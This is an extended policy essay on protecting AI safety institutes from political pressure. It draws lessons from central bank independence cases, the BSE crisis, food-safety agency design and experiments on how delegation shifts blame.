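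Binder (2024) extended the data to 2019 in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* and found that 39% of the banks had faced pressure at least once. Strong legal protection made almost no difference to how often they did. Turkey had by then adopted a law that scored about 0.9, near the 90th percentile, and its central bank was under pressure in 60% of quarters. Pressure was less common in highly democratic countries and those with strong checks and balances. The best predictor of pressure was a nationalist leader or ruling party.

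Inflation also tended to rise after an episode of pressure, even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that people start to expect the bank to give in, and that this expectation pushes prices up. Similarly, if outsiders know that officials have pressured an AI safety institute, they may discount its next report even if the testers changed nothing.

Binder's figures probably understate political pressure because they rely on reports whose writers, as she acknowledges, can miss a private phone call. A governor who gives in before any open conflict may also leave no trace in the reports, so the undercount may be largest where governors are most obedient.

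*Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Thomas Drechsel, 2024) uses presidential records to count more than 800 contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. Because contact doesn't always involve pressure, Drechsel based his estimate on late 1971, when Nixon was pressing the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before an election. He estimated that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by roughly 8% in the long run, with no lasting gain in output.

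That number depends heavily on one episode, in a decade when oil shocks and the end of the dollar's link to gold also raised prices. The count leaves out messages sent through intermediaries and ends before presidents began attacking the Fed on social media. Still, Burns had a fixed term and legal protection from dismissal, and Nixon did not need to dismiss him to influence him.

### Turkey

A determined government can get around legal insulation, as Turkey's president did with the central bank by issuing a decree. Cukierman and colleagues open their article with a children's story in which Frog puts cookies on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can climb the ladder.

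After a banking crisis in 2001, Turkey's parliament gave the central bank governor a five-year term and allowed dismissal only on narrow grounds, such as taking forbidden outside work. In 2018, as Turkey moved to a presidential system, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used a decree to take over the appointment and shorten the term to four years. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main interest rate at 24%. Erdoğan said he had told Çetinkaya several times to cut rates, but Çetinkaya had not done so.

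| Governor | Interest rate | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | Held at 24% | Dismissed July 2019 |
| Murat Uysal | Cut to 8.25%, then raised to 10.25% | Dismissed November 2020 |
| Naci Ağbal | Raised to 19% | Dismissed March 2021, two days after the last rise |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | Cut in stages to 8.5% | Replaced June 2023 |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | Raised to 45% | Resigned February 2024 |

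The Turkish lira fell by as much as 15% when markets opened after the dismissal of Naci Ağbal, the central bank governor. Official inflation reached about 85% in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere that year, but inflation in the euro area peaked below 11%. Erdoğan let a new team raise rates sharply only after he won re-election in 2023, and inflation was still about 31% at the end of 2025.

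In January 2022, Erdoğan also replaced the head of Turkey's statistics institute, Sait Erdal Dinçer, over the 36% annual inflation rate it had reported weeks earlier. Critics already thought that figure was too low, and a group of independent Turkish economists put inflation at over 80%.

A government with a majority can also change the law openly. In Argentina, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner drew on the central bank's reserves to pay for public spending, and the bank's governor resigned in 2010. Two years later she obtained a new charter that made such borrowing easier. But Binder notes that governments rarely weaken a central bank's legal independence. About 1.5% of central banks lost some legal independence each year from 2010 to 2012, far fewer than came under pressure.

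### The Federal Reserve

President Trump spent much of 2025 demanding lower interest rates from Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. In January 2026 his administration opened a criminal investigation of Powell, which it later dropped, according to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed’s Cook*. Kevin Warsh has since succeeded Powell.

The case of Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, tested the law that lets a president remove governors only "for cause". Her term runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency publicly accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. Five days later Trump announced he had fired her. In the Fed's 111 years, no president had tried to fire a governor. A federal court ordered that she stay in office while she sued.

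In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, five of the nine Supreme Court justices left that order in place. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the government's claim that courts cannot review a president's reasons. He wrote that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Otherwise, he wrote, any alleged misstep could become "a ready pretext" for removal, and governors would know it when they voted. He did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong. Trump lost because he had not explained the evidence to her or given her a deadline or a way to respond.

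A footnote let Trump try again to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. In August the White House told her that he was considering it, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October he set up a committee of inquiry, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser, an official he chose to lead another agency and his pick for labor secretary. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for "a predetermined decision" and said she would not take part, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is due on 14 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026).

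The law has held for more than fifteen months against a president determined to overcome it, but by a single vote. It may not hold much longer if judges accept a hearing before Trump's own appointees as fair. Even so, Cook is still setting interest rates, while Burns lasted a few days at CAISI.

### What the Supreme Court now allows

On the day it protected Cook, the Court removed the protection of most other agency heads. In *Trump v. Slaughter* six justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress shield members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition regulator, from dismissal at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out what the Court settled and what it left open:

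| Officials | Position since June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Heads of agencies that issue binding rules, judge cases or sue companies | The president can almost certainly dismiss them at will |
| Federal Reserve governors | Dismissal only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond |
| Judges of special courts such as the Tax Court | Undecided |
| "Inferior officers", who work under an agency head | Undecided |

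Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority on the FTC and dissented on the Fed, saw a contradiction between the two rulings. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked, as quoted by Talking Points Memo. Roberts answered that Congress had kept national banks at a distance from presidents since 1791. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may now need a similar precedent from the country's early years. A body that tests AI models has no obvious precedent of that kind.

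An AI safety institute has two better arguments for protecting its director from removal. First, the Court defined executive power partly as carrying out a law "against private parties", and an institute that only measures and publishes does not do that. Roberts conceded that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, though his examples were the courts and the Fed (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Second, the director would probably be an inferior officer, because the commerce secretary makes the appointment. Before *Slaughter*, the Court accepted removal protection for inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy.

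Both arguments get weaker as an institute gains power. The power over auditors in the draft Great American AI Act looks much more like executive power. Congress might therefore have to choose between an institute that can compel companies and one whose director a president cannot dismiss at will. Other kinds of protection are legally more secure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned the general procedural rules Congress sets for agencies, and that Congress can require the Senate's consent to appointments.

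British law raises no such obstacle. Parliament could give AISI's director a protected term tomorrow, and a later Parliament could take it away.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes America's employment and inflation figures, resembles an AI safety institute more closely than a central bank does, because it makes no policy. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000 in total. Within hours Trump ordered the dismissal of its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, saying without evidence that the numbers were rigged.

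Large revisions are normal because many employers answer the survey late. The commissioner does not compile the figures and sees them only after staff have finished. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. But McEntarfer's four-year term did not protect her from dismissal, so she had no grounds for a case like Cook's.

Trump could remove the commissioner more easily than he could change the bureau's jobs numbers. The bureau published its next report on schedule in September, and the results were worse, with only 22,000 jobs added in August and the June figure revised to a loss. Trump's first nominee to replace the commissioner, the economist E. J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly report. Economists of both parties objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination.

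The bureau's routine protected its figures. It announces release dates far in advance, publishes its methods, and has a large permanent staff that collects answers from more than 100,000 employers. A missing or doctored report would have been obvious, and private payroll firms publish their own estimates. CAISI lacks these protections. It has a small staff, no release calendar, and methods that outsiders can seldom repeat, so in June 2026 officials could stop its reports with an instruction that became public only through a leak.

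McEntarfer's dismissal may still have done damage that isn't visible yet, since every later commissioner will know about it. Good news from the bureau is also easier to doubt now, which could hurt a president who wants to announce it.

### What protected central banks when the law did not

Financial markets reacted fastest. In April 2025 Trump's attacks on Powell sent shares, government bonds and the dollar down together, and the next day he said he had no intention of firing Powell. But markets don't provide reliable protection. They barely moved when Trump announced Cook's dismissal, and Erdoğan tolerated a collapsing currency for years. An AI safety institute lacks even this protection, because bond yields don't depend on whether it publishes. The nearest substitute would be buyers who insist on its reports, such as insurers that refuse to cover a hospital's AI system without one.

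A measurable target also helps. Binder suggests that a single explicit target may attract less pressure than a mandate with two goals. An institute has no such target, but it could have a measurable duty, such as publishing a report on every major model within a fixed number of weeks. Outsiders could then count the late or missing reports.

Professional networks are the one protection that AI safety institutes partly share. When Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell disclosed in January 2026 that he was under criminal investigation, the heads of the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and several other central banks issued a joint statement supporting him. Such support does not always protect officials. Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's statistics office from 2010, corrected the country's understated deficit. The European Union's statisticians vouched for his figures year after year,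 but a Greek court convicted him of breach of duty in 2017 for publishing them without his board's approval.

Like central banks, AI safety institutes have an international network, but its members are less free to speak up for each other. The Bank of England can criticise an American president without losing anything it needs to set interest rates. Britain's AISI needs access to unreleased American models, and the White House has already delayed that access once.

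Powell had another defender whom an institute's director would lack. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said he would oppose every Fed nominee until the investigation was resolved. He could make that threat because the Senate must confirm the Fed's governors, whereas the commerce secretary can appoint the head of the American institute without Senate confirmation.

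## Does separating assessment from decision protect the assessors?

Central banks both forecast inflation and set interest rates, so their record is only a partial guide for experts who advise but don't decide. Food safety is a closer match, because scientists assess how dangerous a food is and ministers decide whether to allow its sale. In Britain in the 1980s, one ministry controlled both jobs. After it failed, governments tried two ways of separating them.

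### One ministry with two duties

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", destroys the brains of cattle. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) acknowledged the first cases in November 1986, and its scientists soon traced the spread to feed that contained the remains of other animals. BSE looked like scrapie, a sheep disease with no known effect on people, and the ministry hoped it was scrapie in a new host. But van Zwanenberg and Millstone explain in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000* that even if BSE was scrapie, nobody could be sure it would still be harmless to humans.

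MAFF had to promote the interests of farmers and the food industry and also protect the public from unsafe food. IRGC (2018), a Swiss-based organisation that studies how governments handle risk, thinks this conflict probably contributed to the ministry's "most optimistic view" of the danger. MAFF also controlled the government's veterinary service and main veterinary laboratory.

Slaughtering almost the whole British herd, the only way to be sure of removing BSE, might have cost £12 billion to £15 billion. Keeping visibly sick cattle out of food would have cost only about £1.5 million up to mid-1988, since there were about 1,200 recorded cases. The ministry did neither, although its own officials recommended in February 1988 that it slaughter sick cattle and compensate the farmers. The minister, John MacGregor, refused because he wanted to know what savings would pay for the policy and thought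 it would hurt exports.

Officials had told ministers that the government would need its Chief Medical Officer's support to keep allowing cattle with BSE into the food supply. They informed him of the disease in March 1988, 17 months after the agriculture ministry first learned of it. This attempt to get political cover failed because he insisted on a committee of outside experts.

### A reassurance with conditions

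The zoologist Sir Richard Southwood chaired the committee. At its first meeting, in June 1988, it insisted that sick cattle no longer go into food and that farmers receive compensation. Its members, who came from outside the ministry, secured these measures in a day, after ministry officials had failed for months to do so.

Southwood's report, in February 1989, was more reassuring. The committee thought it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health, but added that if this was wrong the consequences would be "extremely serious". It recommended no general controls on infected cattle that still looked healthy, although their tissues could also carry the disease. Southwood said in 1996 that a ban on using any cattle brains had seemed "a no-goer", because MAFF already thought the committee's proposals "pretty revolutionary". So the committee had considered what ministers would accept before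 giving its advice, which the public took to be purely scientific.

Ministers then repeated the reassurance without its conditions. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote documents that show how far private and public statements diverged:

| When | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1987 | MAFF restricted information about the disease even within its own veterinary service | Most doctors and scientists heard of BSE only in early 1988 |
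| Early 1988 | A senior official wrote that nobody could say there was no risk to people | Sick cattle still went into food |
| May and June 1990 | Expert advisers said it was unjustified to state categorically that there was no risk | The agriculture minister told MPs of "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe" |

In 1990 the advisers sat on the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which had taken over from Southwood's group. When SEAC drafted a paper on the safety of beef, officials in two departments suggested changes. A MAFF official then assured ministers that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" were gone. One of the deleted passages was a statement that no scientist could guarantee that British beef was safe.

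The reassurance also made it harder for MAFF to act. In November 1989 ministers banned brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food, and claimed that this kept all dangerous material out. Any further precaution would have suggested that the claim was false. Machines that strip the last meat from a carcass also pick up nerve tissue, and several people had raised this danger at a MAFF meeting in September 1989. According to the minutes, those present "agreed not to raise it" further. The people who enforced the rules in slaughterhouses heard the same reassurances as everyone else, and one of their representatives recalled that the rules seemed "a bit of window dressing". In unannounced visits in 1995, inspectors found 48% of the slaughterhouses they checked breaking the rules on banned organs.

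On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain condition, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The European Union banned British beef exports a week later. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than the worst forecasts of the 1990s had predicted.

### What the Phillips Inquiry found

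In 1998 a new Labour government appointed a judge, Lord Phillips, to lead an inquiry into what had happened up to that announcement. His team heard from more than 600 witnesses and reported in October 2000. Phillips concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote. But they had been so afraid of public panic that they gave out information in a way "whose object was sedation".

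Van Zwanenberg and Millstone accept much of this account but not Phillips's conclusion that MAFF did not favour farmers over consumers. They point out that ministers rejected cheap precautions for fear of losing exports, and that officials chose which organs to ban partly because those organs were worth least. In a later book, Millstone and van Zwanenberg (2005) trace how the ministry came to be oriented towards producers. The two views are more compatible than they look, because a ministry that would bear the consequences of bad news can sincerely believe the good news.

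The advisers' position suited both sides. Ministers could say they were only doing what scientists recommended, as ministers did in the pandemic when they claimed to be "following the science". The scientists looked authoritative and influential. But the arrangement did little to protect them when the policy collapsed. According to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, scientists bore much of the public blame for a decade, until Phillips named nearly 30 senior civil servants and eight former ministers. Even then he did not single anyone out for serious blame, and the Telegraph quoted him as warning that anyone hoping to find "villains or scapegoats should go away disappointed".

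Southwood's report, including its "extremely serious" warning, was public from the start, but publication alone did not stop ministers from misusing it. Nobody had the job of correcting a minister who left out the warning. AISI's directors had a milder version of this problem in November 2026, when Burnham's press release left out their letter's words "highly uncertain".

### Two ways to separate

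Britain took food safety away from the agriculture ministry. The government set out its plan in a white paper in January 1998, then invited comments on a draft bill in *The Food Standards Agency*. Parliament passed the law in November 1999, and the Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000. It has its own board, which meets in public, and it answers to Parliament through health ministers. The process took little more than two years, whereas the government has never published a draft of the AI bill that Peter Kyle promised in 2024.

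The FSA's main protection is section 19 of the *Food Standards Act 1999*, which lets it publish its advice to ministers "in such manner as it thinks fit". The Act exempts the FSA from bans on publication, apart from a few listed limits such as data protection, and leaves it to weigh confidentiality against the public interest. The American bill H.R. 9363 would forbid the AI safety institute to publish a company's information without the company's consent. The official notes to the British Act call the FSA's power to publish "an important factor in its influence and independence", but explain that ministers do not have to take its advice. Ministers can give the FSA directions if it fails to perform its duties, according to InforMEA's *Food Standards Act 1999*, a summary of the law, but this is much narrower than a general power to tell it what to do.

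The FSA has used its power to publish even when advising a department with other interests. In *Section 42 advice* (2022), it and its Scottish counterpart published their advice to the trade department, which wants trade deals to go through. Publishing also lets the public see whether caution comes from the assessors or from ministers. In 2003 the Agency's board advised that Britain could replace its ban on eating cattle over thirty months old with a testing scheme. Ministers did not agree until December 2004, and anyone could see that the delay was their choice.

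The FSA separates protecting consumers from promoting farming, but it both assesses risks and advises on policy. The European Union went further with a 2002 law that created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks and publishes its opinions, while the European Commission and the member states decide what to do. *EU vs North America uses of risk analysis* (2014), a post on the food safety blog barfblog, reports that EFSA called this separation "fundamental and enshrined in law", but suggests it may have been part of Europe's problem.

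### Losing the subject instead of the right to publish

In July 2010 a new coalition government moved nutrition policy in England from the FSA to the health department. Policy on food labelling and composition, except where it concerned safety, went to the environment department, which had taken over farming from MAFF. Ministers made these changes by reorganising departments, without amending section 19.

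The evidence that ministers moved diet to the health department to punish the FSA is thin. The move looked like a punishment because the FSA had spent years promoting "traffic light" labels, which mark fatty, salty or sugary food in red, and large food companies had fought them. But it is reasonable for a health department to handle diet, and in 2013 the same government recommended its own voluntary colour-coded label. Whatever ministers intended, the FSA's legal right to publish did not stop them from taking the subject away. AISI lost its work on bias in the same way, and a right to publish would not have prevented that either.

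The drawbacks of the change became clearer in January 2013, when Ireland's food safety authority found horse DNA in 10 of 27 beef burgers it had tested. One burger from Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, contained 29% horsemeat relative to its beef. Other companies soon withdrew ready meals from sale across Europe. Selling horsemeat as beef is mainly fraud, so in England the environment department was responsible for the policy, while the FSA still worked with the local councils that enforced the rules. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, reported that the split had caused confusion about who was responsible and that the government had missed signs of a growing risk of fraud.

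Ministers asked Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety in Belfast, to review the system. His final report, in September 2014, called for a food crime unit, and the FSA set one up the following year. The 2010 reorganisation was probably not the main cause of the scandal, since the fraud ran through several countries, and councils had been cutting food testing to save money. But it left a gap between two bodies, which made it easier for each to assume the other was looking.

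### When two expert bodies disagree

The EU allowed British beef exports to resume in August 1999 under strict conditions, but France refused to accept the beef. In September, France's new food safety agency, AFSSA, advised that scientists still knew too little about how BSE spread to rule out a risk. A month later, the European Commission's scientific committee unanimously found no reason to change the rules.

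Both bodies were separate from the officials who made the decision, and both published their opinions. French ministers followed the French scientists and the Commission followed its own, so each side could claim scientific support. French ministers also had a personal reason for caution, because three former ministers had stood trial earlier that year over blood products contaminated with HIV.

The Commission sued, and in December 2001 the European Court of Justice ruled that France had broken EU law. France backed down the following October. In *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation*, Szawlowska asks who should decide "whose science is better" in such a case. The court avoided that question by applying trade rules.

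The Commission's scientists and AFSSA had not quite contradicted each other, because they answered different questions. The Commission's scientists considered whether the export conditions made British beef about as safe as other European beef, while AFSSA considered whether anyone could rule out a risk, which is a much harder test to pass.

The 2002 law that created EFSA requires EFSA and any official body it disagrees with on a substantial scientific point to either resolve the difference or publish a joint document setting out what they disagree on and where the data are uncertain. AISI and CAISI could adopt the same rule without a new law. If they then reached different conclusions about a model, readers would learn whether they had different findings or had only asked different questions.

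### How strict the separation should be

William Ruckelshaus, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1983, argued for strictly separating assessment from decision. He said risk assessment must rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only", or the public would suspect that policy had shaped it (quoted in Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment*, 1991).

People often cite the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) in support of that position, but the committee that wrote it took only half of it. Congress had asked whether to separate the scientists who assess chemicals from the regulators who control them. The committee divided the work into two parts:

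- **Risk assessment** is the use of facts to estimate harm. It has up to four steps: finding out whether a substance causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of it people are exposed to, and how large the overall risk is.
- **Risk management** is the choice of what to do, taking into account costs, politics and engineering as well as the risk.

The committee wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and decision, but thought that moving assessment to a separate organisation was "not appropriate". It had compared agencies with different structures and found that none had a clear advantage. A separate body would be slower to produce the reports that regulators needed, and moving scientists there would not give them better data. The committee recommended written assessments that explain their assumptions, independent scientific review, and a common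 set of rules for filling gaps in the evidence.

Nobody can keep assessment free of policy, because there are gaps in the evidence. For example, regulators usually have results from animals given very large doses, but want to know how tiny doses affect people. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies committee's report, explains that several mathematical curves may fit the animal results about equally well and give very different answers at low doses.

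Suppose that 10% of mice develop tumours at a dose of 100, and that 50 million people receive a dose of 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore the difference between mice and people.)

| Assumption about low doses | Risk per person | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls in proportion to the dose | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Risk falls with the square of the dose | 1 in 10 million | 5 |
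| There is a safe dose above 0.1 | None | 0 |

Biology can make some curves more plausible than others but often cannot settle the choice. As with ambiguous AI tests, the choice then depends on which mistake people fear more. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy", to distinguish them from the wider political decision about what to do.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that because social and economic considerations always frame an assessment, elected ministers should state and justify that framing in public. Scientists would then show how they gathered and interpreted the evidence within it. In *Risk-assessment policies*, Millstone and colleagues compared an international food standards body and five countries. They found that every system had a policy that framed its assessments, and that the choice was whether to state it openly or leave it hidden.

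In *The evolution of food safety policy-making institutions in the UK*, Millstone and van Zwanenberg call for more separation of powers. Their first remedy for BSE is to take regulation away from departments that sponsor the industry. They cite a European research project which found that countries such as Ireland, which kept both jobs in one institution, generally took fewer precautions against BSE than countries such as Austria, which split them. This is only moderate evidence, since beef exports mattered far more to Ireland than to Austria, but it is consistent with what happened inside the UK's agriculture ministry (MAFF).

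Food safety offers a better case for separating consumer protection from industry promotion than for separating assessment from decision. The National Research Council's committee feared that testers who never meet the people making decisions may answer the wrong question. But testers may also be afraid to answer honestly if their boss is responsible for sales.

### Glyphosate

A dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, tested EFSA's stricter arrangement. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. Hartley (2014) had already listed, following Millstone and colleagues, the policy choices that every assessment contains, and the two bodies differed on several of them:

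| Choice | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| What to assess | Glyphosate and the weedkillers that contain it | Mainly glyphosate itself |
| What counts as evidence | Publicly available studies | Those, plus manufacturers' unpublished studies |
| How to read tumours in mice | As sufficient evidence of cancer in animals | As probably due to chance or to very high doses |

Separation gave EFSA little protection from the dispute that followed. Nearly a hundred scientists signed an open letter against its conclusion. Critics found that the German agency that drafted the assessment had copied passages from the manufacturers' application, and EFSA refused to release some of the companies' studies until an EU court ruled against it in 2019. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, complained in the journal *Nature* in 2018 that people were attacking science agencies for political gain, when their real objection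 was often to the way Europe farms.

Url had a point, but EFSA had also made itself easy to attack. People could not check the studies because they were not allowed to see them, and EFSA had presented its conclusion as plain science, although that conclusion depended partly on choices about evidence. The EU changed the law in 2019 so that EFSA now publishes the studies companies submit.

Politicians were able to avoid much of the decision on glyphosate. In 2023 EFSA found no critical concern that would block renewing the herbicide's approval, though it listed gaps in the data. Member states twice failed to reach the necessary majority for or against renewal, so the Commission renewed the approval for ten years, citing EFSA's assessment. A government could abstain and tell both farmers and environmentalists that someone else had decided.

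### Institutes in departments that promote AI

The American institute, CAISSI, is in a worse position than MAFF's laboratory in one respect. The laboratory worked for a ministry with two conflicting duties, but CAISSI has both duties itself, since its areas of focus have included spreading American AI. Sincere officials in such a body may come to think, as MAFF's did, that the danger from the product is remote and that talking about it would only frighten customers.

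Moving the institute out of the Commerce Department, as some lawmakers have discussed, would help only if the new department had less to gain from AI. The Department of War buys AI, so it would have a different conflict of interest. Britain has the same problem because AISI's new home, the Cabinet Office, is promoting AI across government. Farming had one sponsoring ministry, and the health department was an obvious alternative, but almost every department now hopes to save money with AI. The FSA's own board and legal powers are therefore a better model for AI than a transfer between departments.

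The remedies for BSE and glyphosate also suggest how an institute and its ministers could divide the work. AISI's test of Mythos showed what the model could do on an undefended network. Someone has to decide what this implies for a hospital with one overworked security engineer, because test results alone can't settle that. Ministers could publish a rule in advance, for example that an institute should assume small organisations are undefended unless evidence shows otherwise. The testers would apply the rule and say so in their report. Critics could then challenge the rule, and the minister who chose it, without accusing the testers of distorting the science.

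The institute would also need to make sure officials don't drop the conditions attached to its findings, which nobody did for Southwood's report. Each published finding could include a short statement of its essential conditions, and the director could have a standing duty to publicly correct any official who omits them. A director without a protected post would find that duty hard to carry out, so it depends on the legal safeguards that AISI and CAISI still lack.

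## Does delegation move the blame?

Governments that abstained on glyphosate could hope that angry voters would blame the European Commission. Political scientists and economists have tested whether delegation moves blame in this way, using games played for money, surveys and counts of newspaper articles. It usually moves some of the blame, but the amount ranges from most of it in a laboratory to very little in a survey about damaged roads.

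### Why politicians fear blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to negativity bias, voters' tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, politicians keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass decisions to others, find scapegoats, or join the popular side once they can tell which it is.

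An example with invented numbers shows how the bias can distort a decision. Suppose a minister can approve an AI model for hospitals. The model has a 70% chance of working well, which would earn the minister 10 points of approval, and a 30% chance of failing, which would lose the minister 30. On average the minister would lose 2 points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30), so the minister refuses, even if patients would gain as much from a success as they would lose from a failure. If an institute made the decision instead, and the minister then received 70% less blame and half the credit, approval would earn the minister 0.8 points on average (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 9).

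The loss of credit in this example is realistic. Yang and Potters report that people who made a fair choice themselves earned more reward than people who left it to someone else. But negativity bias makes it worthwhile for a politician to give up that credit to avoid blame.

A German experiment suggests that politicians may not have to give up much credit when they delegate. In *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025) told 2,277 people that residents' satisfaction with street cleaning had either risen or fallen. Participants were more willing to punish a decline than to reward an improvement. They held the cleaning department highly responsible in both cases. They held the mayor less responsible than the department, but more responsible for an improvement than for a decline. This pattern suits the mayor, but it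 would be uncomfortable for an AI safety institute in the cleaning department's place. However, the researchers deliberately chose moderate changes in a dull service, and people may judge a disaster differently.

### Hood's three strategies

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the public administration scholar Christopher Hood sorted ways of avoiding blame into three groups. One is presentational strategies, which shape the story through excuses, wording and timing. AISI used one of these when it described its July 2026 incident as the kind of behaviour its tests exist to uncover.

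Politicians use agency strategies to limit blame by choosing who is formally responsible. In June 2026 President Trump let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results of classified cyber tests. If hackers black out a city with a technique those tests had revealed, reporters will first ask the director, not Trump, why the power company did not know.

Policy strategies rely on rules that leave officials no discretion for anyone to criticise. An institute could give every model the same tests with the same number of attempts, and after an accident the testers could say that they had followed the procedure. Such rules are also useful because they make it harder for ministers to interfere with a test. But a fixed list also protects testers from blame when they know that it is out of date. Officeholders can also avoid blame by staying out of a subject altogether.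 Few people will blame AISI for missing a biased model now that ministers have taken bias out of its remit.

### An unfair split in Zurich

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested an agency strategy on students in groups of four. One student, the decider, divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The decider could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 each to the decider and a partner and 1 each to the other two. The decider could also hand the choice to the partner, who would gain just as much from an unfair split. One of the other two could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

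The table shows how many points, on average, these punishers took away after an unfair split:

| Who or what chose the unfair split | From the decider | From the partner |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The partner, after the decider delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the decider left the choice to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The partner, in a version where the decider could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |

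Delegating to the partner cut the decider's punishment by about 70%. Deciders seem to have expected this, because 56% of them delegated when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning the decider 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

When Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 students play ten rounds, the punishers kept sparing deciders who delegated, even as they gained experience with the tactic. The deciders noticed, and the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

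Delegating a decision to a die protected people from blame less than delegating it to a partner did, probably because nobody can sensibly blame a die. By the same reasoning, a minister who approves a model because it passed an automated test would be less protected than one who can point to an institute and its director.

### Blaming people who had no choice

The partner in Zurich could have chosen the fair split, whereas an AI safety institute usually can't stop a release. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility shows why this difference ought to matter. It divides responsibility for a bad outcome according to how much each person raised its probability.

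Suppose the public thinks there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model will get into hospitals. The minister hands the decision to a body that the public expects to approve such a model 30% of the time, and the body approves it. The minister has raised the probability by 10 points and the body has raised it by another 70, to 100%, so the minister bears an eighth of the responsibility and the body seven eighths. In the experiment, this measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or on people's intentions.

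If the body can only advise, and the minister would have approved the model whatever the advice, the body did not change the probability of approval and so bears no responsibility.

*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (Hill 2015) asked participants to read stories about legislators and government agencies and rate how much blame each deserved. Legislators who passed a matter to an agency received significantly less blame than those who acted directly, even when the agency was powerless to change the outcome. Hill used stories instead of a game in which players divide money because players may not think an unequal split is wrong. But his result agrees with an earlier money game by Zachary Grossman and Regine Oexl, in which players punished the person in charge less when that person used a powerless go-between.

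### Bad roads in Normaltown

Survey evidence on public services is less reassuring for politicians who hope delegation will shift blame. James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, showed 1,000 people in England three photographs of badly damaged streets in a fictional place called Normaltown. Everyone read that local politicians funded the repairs. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of 250, gave each group different information about who managed the work, and asked how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

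| What people read about the management of repairs | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed them | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government managed them | 76.4 |
| A private company managed them under contract | 77.9 |

Politicians who had taken charge of the repairs received about 5 points more blame than those whose role nobody mentioned. Delegating to an in-house unit removed about 4 of those 5 extra points. Delegating to a private contractor made no statistically significant difference.

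Delegation removed about 5% of the blame in Normaltown, compared with 70% in Zurich. The most likely reason is that the person deciding in Zurich gave up the whole choice, while Normaltown's politicians still controlled the money. Ministers who control both an institute's budget and the decisions about AI models are more like Normaltown's politicians.

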